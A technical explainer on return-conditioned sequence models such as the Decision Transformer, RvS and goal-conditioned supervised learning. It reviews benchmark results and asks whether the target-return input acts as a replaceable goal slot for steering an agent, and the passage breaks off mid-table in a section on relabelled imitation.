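# Return-conditioned sequence models and whether their target input is a goal slot

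## What these models are and what would count as a goal slot

A return-conditioned sequence model is a neural network that learns to choose actions from recordings of another agent's behaviour. During training, it learns to predict each recorded action from what had happened so far and how well the rest of the episode went. At test time the outcome isn't known yet, so the user enters the result they want, and the network outputs the kind of action that came before such results in the recordings. The best-known example is the Decision Transformer of 2021, which uses the transformer, the architecture behind language models.

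The typed-in target is attractive to anyone who wants to control an agent, because most trained agents have no place where a person could read or write their objective. These models do have one, and it holds a number or a short description. It is much less clear that changing this target does what changing an objective should do, which is to make the same agent pursue something else with the same knowledge and skill.

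### The basic terms in a four-state example

*Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) uses a small environment with four *states*, which are the situations an agent can be in. In state s₀ the agent has two *actions*. Action a₂ earns a *reward* of 1 and ends the episode in s₂. Action a₁ earns a reward of 2 and leads to s₁, where the only action, a₃, earns a reward of −1 and ends the episode in s₃. The *return* is the sum of rewards over the episode, so both routes from s₀ have a return of 1, although a₁ earns more at first. The *return-to-go* is the same sum counted from the present step onwards, so it is 1 at s₀ and −1 at s₁.

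A *policy* gives each action a probability in each state. A *value function* estimates the return that a policy will collect from a state, or from a state and an action. The value of a₁ at s₀ is 1 rather than 2 because it includes the loss that follows. Ordinary reinforcement learning finds good policies by trying actions and observing rewards. In *offline reinforcement learning*, the learner gets a fixed set of trajectories recorded from a *behaviour policy* and cannot collect more. The simplest way to use these records is *behaviour cloning*, supervised learning that predicts the recorded action from the state, regardless of the outcome. Given one recording of each route from s₀, a cloned policy takes a₁ and a₂ half the time each.

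Return-conditioned learning gives behaviour cloning an extra input. Srivastava and colleagues define the resulting policy, which they call a behaviour function, by counting. Take all recorded segments that start in state s, last H steps and collect a total reward of R. The probability of action a is the share of those segments that began with a:

B(a | s, R, H) = Nₐ(s, R, H) / N(s, R, H)

In the four-state environment the counts give one action for each request that the records can answer.

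| State | Reward wanted | Steps allowed | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ | 2 | 1 | a₁ |
| s₀ | 1 | 1 | a₂ |
| s₀ | 1 | 2 | a₁ |
| s₁ | −1 | 1 | a₃ |

Larger environments have too many states to count, so a neural network approximates the table and fills in combinations that never occurred. Unlike a value function, which predicts the return from an action, the network takes the return as an input and outputs an action. The procedure doesn't search for the best action, so the agent earns a high return only if the user requests one and the resulting actions achieve it.

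Two groups arrived at this idea in 2019. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, proposed feeding rewards in as commands, such as "so much reward within so much time", instead of predicting them. Any past stretch of behaviour then counts as a successful execution of whatever command it happened to fulfil. A single run of 1,000 steps therefore yields roughly half a million training examples, one for each pair of start and end points. Srivastava and colleagues supplied the working algorithm. Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019), in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, started from the observation that even a trajectory that is a bad example of how to maximise reward is a perfect example of how to get exactly the reward it got. They acknowledged that their method fell significantly short of the best reinforcement learning of the day. Both groups let the agent gather its own data during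 training. According to *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the approach has since had most of its success with transformers trained on fixed datasets of recorded behaviour.

### Factored and unfactored agents

Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes the decision problem in a form that helps to locate the goal. The task g appears in the reward function r_g(s, a) and the policy π(a | h, g), where h is the history of observations and actions. It does not appear in the transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a, e), which depend only on the present state s, the action a and the environment e.

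A factored agent has the same separation between its parts. A world model, a learned predictor of what each action leads to, generates possible futures. A goal test or a value function scores them, and a search compares the scores and picks an action. If such an agent has a correct model of the four states and the goal "end in s₃", the search finds the route through s₁ and picks a₁. If the goal is changed to "end in s₂", the search picks a₂. The world model is unchanged and still predicts that a₁ leads to s₁.

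An unfactored agent is a single network that maps the history and the target to an action, mixing both inputs in the same layers. Zhu observes that a policy, a forward model (which predicts the result of an action) and an inverse model (which infers the action from its result) are different conditional distributions of one joint distribution over actions and future observations. A return-conditioned network learns only one of these conditionals, the action given the past and the outcome. It learns about the world only as far as that helps it predict actions, and it has no separate component that an engineer could inspect to check that a new target hadn't changed that knowledge.

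Factoring comes in degrees, though. A world model can be used with many goals, but a learned value function is specific to the reward function it was fitted to. An agent that relies heavily on its value function and searches only a few steps ahead will lose much of its skill when someone changes the goal.

### The idea of a replaceable goal

Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposed aligning an AI system by replacing its goal, under the slogan "Just Retarget the Search". He had in mind agents whose training provides no goal input. The proposal assumes that the trained system contains an internal concept of something worth aiming at, such as what the user intends, and that training has produced a general-purpose search process inside the system that accepts different goals. With good enough tools for reading a network's internals, an engineer would find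 the concept and the search, then set the concept as the search's target. Wentworth argued that this would eliminate the inner alignment problem, the risk that a system ends up pursuing something other than its training objective, and leave only the problem of picking the right target.

Return-conditioned models, by contrast, have a target input by design, so researchers don't need to look for one. But there is no assurance that the models use this input to guide a search.

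The main objection in the comments under Wentworth's post is that efficient search depends on heuristics, which may fit only one goal. This objection applies to every kind of goal slot. One commenter gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with evaluation rules specialised for winning. If its goal were changed to maximising the number of pawns it ever has, the search would still run, but the evaluation rules and endgame tables would be useless. A defender replied with the example of a maze, where straight-line distance is a helpful guide to any destination because it depends on the environment and not on the goal. Both examples are correct, so a goal slot is always a slot for some range of goals, and anyone who claims to have found one should state the range.

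A small experiment suggests that an agent can work without a goal slot. *Can We Change the Goals of a Toy RL Agent?*, a write-up of preliminary research from June 2025, describes a 5-million-parameter transformer trained by ordinary reinforcement learning to play Craftax, a two-dimensional Minecraft-like game. Simple classifiers could predict the agent's next achievement from its internal activations, but classifiers that saw only the raw observation did about as well, and pushing the activations in the directions the classifiers had found did not redirect the agent. The experimenter then retrained copies of the agent on new rewards, such as one only for killing cows, and transplanted the weights that had changed most into the original. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 weights was enough to match the retrained copy on the new reward. The experimenter interprets these weights as reflexes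 tied to particular goals, rather than a shared place where any goal could be inserted. The result comes from one agent in one game, but it shows that an agent can be redirected without finding a goal slot, so redirection alone is weak evidence that one exists.

### How much reward, or which outcome

In this literature, "target" refers to two kinds of input. A return token is the number that a return-conditioned policy receives, and it specifies how much reward the user wants. Whoever labelled the recordings had already decided what counts as reward. A goal token can specify which outcome the user wants.

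The four-state example shows how the two differ. If the command sets no limit on steps and requests a total of 1 from s₀, both recorded routes qualify, so the policy picks a₁ or a₂ with equal probability. A user who cares whether the episode ends in s₂ or s₃ can't express that preference by changing the requested total, but can express it with the command "reach s₃". Schmidhuber already allowed for commands that name a final state as well as an amount of reward. Srivastava and colleagues listed "reach state S in fewer than T time steps" as a possible command, though they ran their experiments on returns alone. Schmidhuber also let the reward be a vector, with separate entries for such things as time, energy and pain. This lets a user trade one recorded quantity against another, which a single number doesn't permit, but it still doesn't give the user a free choice of objective.

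Return tokens pose a further difficulty, because changing a goal slot has to leave competence unchanged, and setting a low target return may not. Kumar and colleagues describe the actions that lead to mediocre returns as ideal supervision "for a mediocre policy", and in the experiments of Srivastava and colleagues the low returns came from early training, which began with random actions. If most of the bad chess games in a data set come from weak players, a request to lose will probably produce weak play rather than the play of a strong player trying to lose. In that case the target return controls skill at least as much as it controls the objective.

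### Four tests for a goal slot

A goal slot is a place where a person can change an agent's objective without changing its beliefs or its competence. Four tests let us check whether a network has one.

The outcome should follow the request. To measure this *steerability*, an experimenter runs the agent at many targets and compares the returns obtained with those requested. Srivastava and colleagues tested this on LunarLander, a simulated landing task, with 100 episodes per target. They found a correlation of about 0.98, even though most of the later training data had returns near the maximum, but some of their agents failed to produce very low returns when asked. Correlation is also a lenient measure, since an agent that always delivered half of the request would score 1. Steerability also depends on how the target enters the network. Srivastava and colleagues got very inconsistent results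 when they simply appended the command to the state, and Kumar and colleagues also did better with a network in which the target multiplies the internal signals, which makes the target hard to ignore.

Changing the request should leave the agent's implied beliefs unchanged. An unfactored network has no belief component to inspect, so "implied beliefs" has to mean the transition probabilities under which its choices would make sense. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, show that this can be an exact notion. Planning combines a world model and a goal to get a policy; they run the inference the other way and recover the world model from the policy and its goals. Their method poses either-or goals. A maintenance robot with the instruction "repair the machine or fetch an engineer" has to start on one of the two, and if it is competent, its first move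 reveals which has the better odds. Enough such questions pin down each transition probability P to within

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where n is the number of sub-goals in a row that the agent can handle and δ is its failure rate relative to the best possible agent. For a transition with probability one half and a δ of zero, the error is at most about 0.22 at n = 11 and 0.07 at n = 101. For agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, Richens and colleagues prove that the policy determines nothing about the transition probabilities.

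The theorem covers deterministic policies that are competent across many composite goals in a finite, fully observed environment. It doesn't cover a policy that accepts only a number, because nobody can pose an either-or question to such a policy. We can still check the policy for consistency by testing whether one set of probabilities explains its actions at every target. It fails if a higher target makes it act as though a gamble had become more likely to succeed. This can happen because the target return in training is the return the episode actually achieved, which depends partly on luck.

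A goal slot should still work for requests outside the data. For a requested reward of 5 within one step at s₀, the counting formula gives zero divided by zero, so the definition provides no answer and the network's output depends on how it happens to extrapolate. Schmidhuber expected extrapolation to "even more reward within even less time" and suggested requesting twice the highest total so far. Kumar and colleagues likewise claimed generalisation to larger returns, although their training step uses only returns that the agent has already obtained. Srivastava and colleagues were more careful in evaluation, keeping their requests close to observed returns. A factored agent has an advantage in principle because it can search for a way to meet a request that no recording met, as long as its world model is accurate.

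Finally, the request should guide behaviour throughout the episode. Srivastava and colleagues update the command at every step by subtracting the reward just received and reducing the time allowed by one step. For example, if the command at s₀ is a total of 1 in two steps, the policy picks a₁ and earns 2. The command then becomes −1 in one step, and the table correctly gives a₃. The program around the network makes these updates, so the goal persists partly because of the program. Schmidhuber described a harder variant, in which a recurrent network receives the command once and has to carry it in memory. The update rule also raises the outstanding request after a penalty, so a penalty of 3 adds 3 to it. On LunarLander this led to commands that no state could satisfy, so Srivastava and colleagues capped the requested return at an estimate of the maximum achievable.

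## How the Decision Transformer turns a desired return into an input

The Decision Transformer keeps the scheme of the 2019 methods, including the program that updates the request after each reward. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained the network on fixed datasets and changed its input. The request is now a return-to-go with no limit on the number of steps, and the network receives recent history as well as the current state.

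### From recordings to a training loss

The recordings list a state, an action and a reward for each step. Before training, a program relabels them, replacing the reward at each step t with the return-to-go,

R̂ₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T

where T is the last step. A trajectory then has the form

(R̂₁, s₁, a₁, R̂₂, s₂, a₂, …, R̂_T, s_T, a_T)

Each return-to-go comes before the action in the sequence, so when the network predicts an action, its input already contains the total reward received over the rest of the episode. Replacing rewards with returns-to-go loses no information about rewards, because the difference between one return-to-go and the next is the reward in between.

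A transformer operates on a sequence of vectors called tokens. Chen and colleagues use three learned linear layers, one each for returns, states and actions, to turn each item into a vector of 128 numbers. When the state is a game screen, a small image-processing network replaces the linear layer. They then add a learned vector for the time step to all three of that step's tokens. The transformer receives the last K steps as 3K tokens. K was 20 for most of the simulated robots and 30 or 50 for Atari games.

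Inside the network, each attention layer replaces the vector at position i with a weighted average of the vectors up to that position:

zᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ, with wᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ⟨qᵢ, kⱼ⟩ and j ≤ i

Here q, k and v are learned linear transformations of the tokens, and the softmax turns the match between qᵢ and each kⱼ into weights that sum to one. Restricting the sum to j ≤ i keeps later tokens out of a prediction, including the action the network has to predict. The return reaches the output the same way as every other token, so its effect on the action depends on the learned weights.

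A final layer predicts an action at the position of each state token. The loss compares this prediction with the recorded action, using squared error for continuous actions such as motor forces and cross-entropy for discrete ones such as joystick moves, and is averaged over the steps. Chen and colleagues also tried predicting states and returns, but left them out because performance did not improve. The standard network therefore has no output that forecasts the result of an action or indicates that a target is impossible.

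### Three steps with numbers

An invented episode has three steps, with rewards of 2, 0 and 3, and each action is a single steering value. The fifth column shows what the half-trained network might predict.

| Step | Reward | Return-to-go | Recorded action | Predicted action | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.01 |

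The network predicts the action at step 2 from the tokens 5, s₁, 0.5, 3 and s₂. The loss is the mean of the last column, 0.02, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it.

At test time there is no recording, so the user supplies the first return token. If the user enters 6, the network receives 6 and s₁ and outputs an action. Suppose the environment then returns a new state and a reward of 2. The program subtracts the reward from 6, leaving 4, appends the new tokens and runs the network again.

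| Step | Return token | Reward received | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

By the third step the input is 6, s₁, a₁, 4, s₂, a₂, 3, s₃. With K = 2, the program would have dropped the first three tokens, and the input would reflect the original request of 6 only through the running remainder.

In training, the return token is always accurate because it is computed after the episode ends. At test time it is a desired return, and it is accurate only if the rewards happen to add up to it. If the last reward had been 1 instead of 3, the episode would have ended 2 short of the target, and nothing in the loop would have flagged this as an error.

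Chen and colleagues chose the initial target returns by hand. For two of the simulated robots, they used roughly an expert policy's return. For a third, HalfCheetah, they found that half the expert return worked better, because its datasets contain lower returns relative to an expert's. In two of the four Atari games, they set the target at about five times the highest return in the data.

### The results of 2021

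Chen and colleagues mainly compared the Decision Transformer with conservative Q-learning (CQL), then a leading value-based method for offline data. CQL learns a value for each action in each state by bootstrapping, which means moving each step's estimate towards the reward received plus the next step's estimate. A policy that picks the action with the highest estimate tends to pick actions whose values are overestimated, so CQL deliberately lowers the estimates for actions outside the data. Chen and colleagues conjectured that the Decision Transformer doesn't need this pessimism because it never optimises against a learned estimate.

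The Atari experiments used 1% of a replay dataset, or 500,000 of the 50 million steps an agent took while learning to play. In the table below, scores are scaled so that random play is 0 and a professional gamer is 100. The last two columns give results for behaviour cloning on all the recordings and on the 10% with the highest returns.

| Game | Decision Transformer | CQL | Cloning, all | Cloning, best 10% |
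|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 211.1 | 138.9 | 28.5 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 104.2 | 17.3 | 6.6 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 111.9 | 85.2 | 2.5 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.1 |

The Decision Transformer scored higher than CQL in Breakout, though its scores had a spread of 97.5 points across three training runs, and it scored far lower in Qbert. The two had similar scores in Pong, and both played barely better than chance in Seaquest.

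The locomotion tasks come from D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets, and use three simulated bodies called HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker. Each body has three datasets. The "medium" dataset comes from a policy about a third as good as an expert, "medium-replay" contains the training history of an agent up to that level, and "medium-expert" combines the medium data with an equal amount of expert behaviour. Chen and colleagues report average scores over these nine datasets of 74.7 for the Decision Transformer, 63.9 for CQL and 46.4 for behaviour cloning, where an expert scores 100.

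The Decision Transformer's lead over CQL probably came from outdated CQL scores, which Chen and colleagues had copied from the paper that introduced CQL. Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021), in *RvS*, did not use published CQL scores for these tasks because they came from an older version of the datasets, with faults that a newer version fixes. They reran CQL on the newer version, where its nine scores average 80.6, compared with 74.7 for the Decision Transformer. Most of the difference comes from the medium-replay datasets, where CQL scores 77.1 and the Decision Transformer scores 62.0.

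The evidence for the Decision Transformer is stronger on tasks where the reward arrives long after the action that earned it. In Key-to-Door, an agent passes through a room with a key, an empty room and a room with a door. Reaching the door earns a reward of 1, but only if the agent picked up the key at the start. The training data consisted of random actions, which succeed 3.1% of the time. Trained on 10,000 of these trajectories, the Decision Transformer succeeded in 94.6% of episodes and CQL in 13.3%. With 1,000 trajectories, the rates were 71.8% and 13.1%.

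The return-to-go explains the gap. In a successful episode it equals 1 from the first step, so the step at which the agent picks up the key is already labeled with the final outcome. CQL has to pass the reward back through one estimate after another. But cloning only the successful episodes worked just as well, with 95.1% and 69.9%, so conditioning on the return had no advantage over using the outcomes to discard failures.

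A further test on Hopper moved each trajectory's entire reward to its final step. The return-to-go then stays at the full total until the end, since earlier steps have no reward to subtract. On the medium-expert, medium and medium-replay data, the Decision Transformer scored 107.3, 60.7 and 78.5, close to its results with ordinary rewards. CQL's scores on the same datasets fell from 111.0, 58.0 and 48.6 to 9.0, 5.2 and 2.0.

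A later replication found a much smaller problem. *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Omori, Dong and Ross, 2025) moved the rewards in the same way, and CQL scored 42.4, 73.9 and 83.1 on those three datasets. Delay does hurt CQL, which averaged only 40.8 over all nine locomotion datasets in the replication, but the near-total failure in 2021 must be due in large part to how Chen and colleagues ran CQL.

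### Cloning only the best recordings

Since filtering solved Key-to-Door, the Decision Transformer might only be imitating the recordings whose returns match the request. Chen and colleagues tested this with *percentile behaviour cloning*, which clones only the top X% of the data, ranked by episode return. They used eight datasets: D4RL's medium and medium-replay data for the three bodies, and two similar sets they generated for a simple reaching task. Cloning the top 10% averaged 56.7, the top 25% 52.7, the top 40% 49.4, and all the data 39.5. They report an average of 56.1 for the Decision Transformer, although the eight scores they list for it average 54.9.

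On these tasks, requesting a high return works about as well as imitating only the tenth of the data with the highest returns. Chen and colleagues point out that percentile cloning isn't a realistic method, because finding the best percentage requires trying the resulting policies in the environment. But their own method has the same weakness, since somebody has to find a good target return. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the target return as a setting that can add significantly to the tuning effort when the right value is unknown.

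The results were different on Atari, where cloning the best tenth of the data scored 28.5 in Breakout and 2.5 in Pong, compared with the Decision Transformer's 267.5 and 106.1. In most games, cloning improved when it used more of the data. Chen and colleagues suggest that a tenth of the 500,000 steps, or 50,000, is too few to learn a game from, whereas the Decision Transformer trains on all of them and can learn from bad play what the screen shows and how the game responds.

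The number of steps can't be the only factor, because cloning a tenth of the steps worked well on the medium-replay datasets for the simulated bodies, which contain between 25,000 and 400,000 steps. The type of input probably matters too. A simulated body's state is a short list of numbers such as joint positions, while an Atari network has to learn to interpret images before it can imitate actions. Qbert is an exception to the pattern, since the Decision Transformer did no better there than cloning all the data.

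### Dropping the transformer

If the benefit comes from knowing the outcome, a simpler network should do nearly as well. Emmons and colleagues tested this with RvS (reinforcement learning via supervised learning). Their network has two fully connected layers of 1,024 units and no attention. It receives only the current state and the target, joined into one list of numbers. They also tested goals as targets, but for the locomotion tasks they used returns, expressed as the average reward per remaining step.

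Three quite different methods have similar average scores over the nine locomotion datasets: 71.7 for RvS, 74.7 for the Decision Transformer and 74.0 for cloning the best tenth. The rerun CQL scores higher, at 80.6. On datasets of purely random behaviour, both return-conditioned methods nearly fail, with 3.8 for RvS and 3.9 for the Decision Transformer, while CQL reaches 10.1. So the transformer adds little on tasks where the state contains everything relevant. This result doesn't carry over to Atari, which Emmons and colleagues left out. Chen and colleagues found that removing the history there hurt badly in three of four games.

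Emmons and colleagues attribute much of the performance to the size of the network and to regularisation, which limits how closely it can fit the training data. They reason that a network with a target input has to represent a good policy along with the bad ones that produced low returns, which takes more capacity than ordinary cloning. It also has to generalise to new targets, which calls for regularisation. The right balance between capacity and regularisation is hard to find offline. On a set of kitchen tasks for a robot arm, several versions of their network predicted held-out actions almost equally well, but their returns differed by a factor of up to 1.4.

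The choice of target mattered even more, and adding a return input can evidently make a policy much worse. On those kitchen tasks, return-conditioned RvS averaged 1.0 out of 100, while behavior cloning without any target averaged 51.5.

Emmons and colleagues also examined how the network uses the target return. The medium-expert dataset for the Walker task contains mediocre and expert behaviour. A target of 100 produced a return of about 70, and a target of 110 produced about 105. Across the whole range of targets, the policy reproduced one of the two recorded behaviours and nothing in between. They conclude that the network is in effect imitating a subset of the demonstrations, which the target selects. They tuned the target separately for each group of tasks and settled on values from 40 to 110.

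This bears on whether the target return is a goal slot, because on such data it determines whose behaviour the model copies. When given a lower target, the model reproduces the mediocre walker's gait and level of competence.

### Letting the network propose the target

Choosing a target by hand becomes impractical when one network plays many games, because a good return in one game may be impossible in another. In *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) trained one 200-million-parameter network on 41 Atari games and used the network's own predictions to set the target.

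They changed the order of the tokens, so that each step reads

(oₜ, R̂ₜ, aₜ, rₜ)

where oₜ is the screen, cut into 36 patches. With the observation in front of the return, the network can learn to predict the return from the situation. Lee and colleagues reduce every reward to −1, 0 or 1 and round returns to whole numbers between −20 and 100. The network then outputs a probability for each possible return, much as a language model does for each possible next word.

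Left alone, these probabilities reflect the recordings, which range from beginners' play to experts'. To get expert play, Lee and colleagues tilt them upwards. They sample the target return R with a probability proportional to

P(R | history) × exp(κ (R − R_low) / (R_high − R_low))

where R_low and R_high are the ends of the range and κ, which they set to 10, controls the strength of the tilt. They derive this from Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the probability of behaviour being expert-level grows exponentially with its return.

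Suppose the network assigns probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01 to returns of 10, 40 and 70. The exponential factor weights 40 about 12 times as heavily as 10, and 70 about 148 times as heavily as 10. After rescaling, the probabilities of drawing each return as the target are 0.12, 0.62 and 0.26. A return of 100 to which the network assigns a probability of one in a million would be drawn only about 0.03% of the time. The procedure therefore favours high returns but rarely selects one that is extremely unlikely under the network's predictions. It draws a new target at every step, so it does not subtract rewards from an earlier target.

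Chen and colleagues had used the same idea in a small demonstration. They trained a transformer on 1,000 random walks through a 20-node graph and weighted its predicted returns strongly toward short paths. The routes it produced were close to the shortest possible, and about 16% of them combined pieces of different walks.

With this change, the user can no longer request a specific return, such as 40, and can only set κ. At κ = 0 the procedure imitates the recordings, and at higher values it targets the better outcomes among those it predicts. The network still receives a target return as input, but that target now serves a fixed objective, which is to score as high as seems likely.

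Averaged across the 41 games, leaving out the best and worst quarters, the network scored 126% of human performance, compared with 101% for the recordings. It beat a version without return tokens in 31 games. Performance improved as the network grew from 10 million to 200 million parameters, whereas CQL didn't improve with size. Agents trained on a single game were stronger. Lee and colleagues had the resources for only one training run, so they couldn't measure how much the result would vary between runs.

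One experiment by Lee and colleagues bears on why filtering failed on Atari in 2021. A model trained to clone only the best tenth of their multi-game data did worse than a Decision Transformer of the same size trained on everything. The Decision Transformer also got worse when trained on only the best tenth. A shortage of data can't explain these results, because the full dataset has 4.1 billion steps and even a tenth of it is very large. The network seems to learn something useful about the games from bad play, and the return token lets it do so without copying that play at test time.

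One weakness of the tilt is that it uses the same formula for all games. In *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer*, Tatematsu and Wachi (2025) plotted how often recordings with a given return came from an expert. In the game Amidar, the curve is closer to a bell shape than to an exponential, so asking for ever more reward moves the target past the range where experts play. In TimePilot, the curve rises roughly exponentially but stops far below 100. They replace the assumed curve with the share of episodes with return R that carry an expert label, calculated from each game's own data.

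Tatematsu and Wachi also found that the network's predicted returns can be wrong. In Breakout, the predictions tend to be lower than the returns in the data. Their method compares the two distributions during the first few frames, and the further apart they are, the more weight it gives to the return frequencies in the data. Neither correction requires further training, and the paper reports better play across a wide range of Atari games.

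### Comparisons with value-based methods since 2025

Bhargava and colleagues argued in 2024 that the Decision Transformer is the better choice when rewards are sparse or the data are poor. Omori and colleagues repeated those experiments and added filtered behaviour cloning with a small fully connected network. They used the nine locomotion datasets, with all reward moved to the final step, and two robot-arm tasks from the Robomimic collection, in which an episode either succeeds or fails. The filter kept the top 10% of locomotion trajectories and the successful robot-arm episodes.

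| Data | Filtered cloning | Decision Transformer | CQL | Plain cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion, average score | 78.2 | 75.4 | 40.8 | 38.7 |
| Robomimic, success rate | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

The Decision Transformer clearly beats CQL here, as Bhargava and colleagues had found. But filtered cloning does at least as well as the Decision Transformer, with about half the parameters and a third of the training time. Its lead is small compared with the variation between runs, and it loses by 12 points on Hopper's medium data, so a cautious reading is that the two are about equal.

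Omori and colleagues explain this with a thought experiment. If an episode can only succeed or fail, the return-to-go only labels each recording as good or bad. A network trained with these labels and then asked for success should act much like one trained only on the successes. They also suggest that the Decision Transformer is rarely preferable for robot tasks with raw state inputs, including those with frequent rewards. For frequent rewards, they rely on earlier work rather than their own experiments.

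In *A Comparison Between Decision Transformers and Traditional Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Caunhye and Jeewa (2025) tested both dense and sparse rewards on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. Besides CQL, they included implicit Q-learning (IQL), a value-based method that avoids estimating the value of actions outside the data. The dense condition uses D4RL's ordinary step-by-step rewards. In the sparse condition, a trajectory counts as 1 if its return is in the top quarter of the dataset and as 0 otherwise. The scores are averages over four runs.

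| Ant dataset | DT, dense | CQL, dense | IQL, dense | DT, sparse | CQL, sparse | IQL, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 88.0 | 99.5 | 95.5 | 87.9 | 91.6 | 84.5 |
| Medium-replay | 88.1 | 93.0 | 97.5 | 66.3 | 72.0 | 42.1 |
| Medium-expert | 90.2 | 107.0 | 124.2 | 120.6 | 103.4 | 86.0 |
| Expert | 122.5 | 122.0 | 125.2 | 119.3 | 120.5 | 120.6 |
| Average | 97.2 | 105.4 | 110.6 | 98.5 | 96.9 | 83.3 |

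With dense rewards, the value-based methods, CQL and IQL, scored higher on average than the Decision Transformer. They also trained faster, with IQL taking 2 hours and CQL 5, compared with 7.5 for the Decision Transformer. With sparse rewards, the Decision Transformer scored slightly higher on average than CQL and much higher than IQL, but this advantage depends on a single dataset. It had the best score in only one of the eight comparisons, medium-expert with sparse rewards. In most cases, its results varied less between runs than those of the other two methods.

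That one win is odd, because the Decision Transformer scored 30 points more when it had less information about rewards. Caunhye and Jeewa suggest that sequence modelling is good at connecting a rare reward with the actions that led to it. The target offers a simpler explanation. In the sparse condition, a target of 1 matches only the best quarter of the data, which in a half-expert dataset should be almost entirely expert behaviour. In the dense condition, the experimenter has to choose the target, and Emmons and colleagues had found on Walker that a slightly low one produces behaviour like the mediocre half of such a dataset. Testing several targets in the dense condition would show whether the choice of target explains the gap.

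Researchers continue to build on the Decision Transformer for reasons other than its benchmark scores. *Decision Titan* (Waide and Lieck, 2026) gave it a long-term memory by letting some of its weights change during an episode. In tests where the agent had to repeat a sequence of instructions after a delay, it could use information from up to 20 times further back than its attention window reaches. The training data for these tests came from a hand-written policy that never makes a mistake, so every return-to-go was 0, the maximum, and the return token could not be used to select between better and worse behavior.

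## Goal states as inputs, and planning in the Trajectory Transformer

A user can choose between outcomes, and not just amounts of reward, only if the network is trained on examples labelled with outcomes, such as where a robot arm left a cube. Any set of recorded trajectories can supply these labels, because the final state of each trajectory can serve as its label.

### Hindsight relabelling

*Hindsight relabelling* replaces the goal an agent was given with a state it actually reached. For example, if an agent sets out for the kitchen but ends up in the garage, its trajectory is still a good demonstration of how to reach the garage, so it is relabelled with the garage as the goal.

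Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*, trace the idea to work by Leslie Kaelbling in 1993. It became popular in 2017 with hindsight experience replay, which recomputes the rewards as though the agent had been given the new goal and then trains a value function on the altered records. Ghosh and colleagues dropped the value function. Their method, *goal-conditioned supervised learning* (GCSL), repeats four steps:

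1. Draw a goal g from the range of goals that the user cares about.
2. Run the current policy for T steps with g as its input.
3. For every pair of steps in the resulting trajectory, store the example (sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊ₕ, h), which records that the agent took action aₜ in state sₜ and was in state sₜ₊ₕ after h steps.
4. Train the policy to predict aₜ from sₜ, the goal sₜ₊ₕ and the number of steps h, using all the examples stored so far.

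The original goal g plays no part in the fourth step.

GCSL aims to maximise the probability that the agent is at its goal when the episode ends. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the policy that best fits the relabelled data achieves this if actions have deterministic results and the policy that collected the data had some chance of taking every action. If the agent once took an action in state s, h steps before it was at g, then g must still be reachable in h − 1 steps after that action. A policy that only picks such actions always keeps g reachable in the steps that remain, so the agent is at g when the episode ends.

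The guarantee weakens quickly when the fit is imperfect. If the network's action probabilities are off by at most ε, the success rate falls short of the best possible by less than εT. With 50 steps and an ε of 0.01, that still allows half the attempts to fail. Where outcomes depend on chance, Ghosh and colleagues offer only a lower bound on the success rate J:

J(π) ≥ J_GCSL(π) − 4T(T − 1)α² + C

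Here J_GCSL measures how well the policy π fits the relabelled data, α is the largest difference between π and the policy that collected the data, and C does not depend on π. With T = 50 and α = 0.01, the subtracted term is 0.98, and J can't exceed 1.

The objective also doesn't measure how long the agent takes. A route that circles the house before entering the garage counts as much as a direct one if both end in the garage. The learned routes were still fairly direct, which Ghosh and colleagues attribute to the network using the same weights for all values of h. In their main experiments they even left h out of the input.

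The GCSL experiments used five simulated tasks: navigating four rooms, pushing an object, landing a spacecraft, opening a door and turning an object with a robotic claw. They compared GCSL with a value-based method that uses hindsight experience replay and with PPO, a standard method that improves a policy directly from fresh trials. GCSL matched or beat both on every task except door opening, where PPO was slightly better. It learned much more slowly when a fixed policy collected all the data, which suggests it may also struggle offline, where no new data can be collected.

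### When relabelled imitation makes a policy worse

Relabelling pools the actions that the agent took in pursuit of all its goals. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, show that this pooling can undo what the agent has already learned. They split each round of training into an averaging step and an improvement step:

β(a | s) = Σₑ β(a | s, e) p(e | s)

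π(a | s, e) ∝ Q(s, a, e) β(a | s)

In the first line, β(a | s, e) is the policy that collected the data when its goal was e, and p(e | s) is how often it had that goal in state s. In the second line, Q(s, a, e) is the probability that outcome e follows action a, with more weight on outcomes that come soon. This step favours actions that lead to e, so the new policy is always at least as good at reaching e as the pooled behaviour was. But the pooled behaviour may be much worse than the policy the agent already had for e.

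A simplified version of one of their test problems has two levers and two goals, A and B. Lever 1 leads to A with probability 0.7 and to B with probability 0.3. Lever 2 leads to B with probability 0.4 and otherwise to nothing. The agent already behaves perfectly, pulling lever 1 when asked for A and lever 2 when asked for B. If users ask for A and B equally often, one round of relabelled imitation changes the policy for B as follows.

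| Lever | Share of all pulls | Chance of B | Pulls that led to B | New policy for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.43 |
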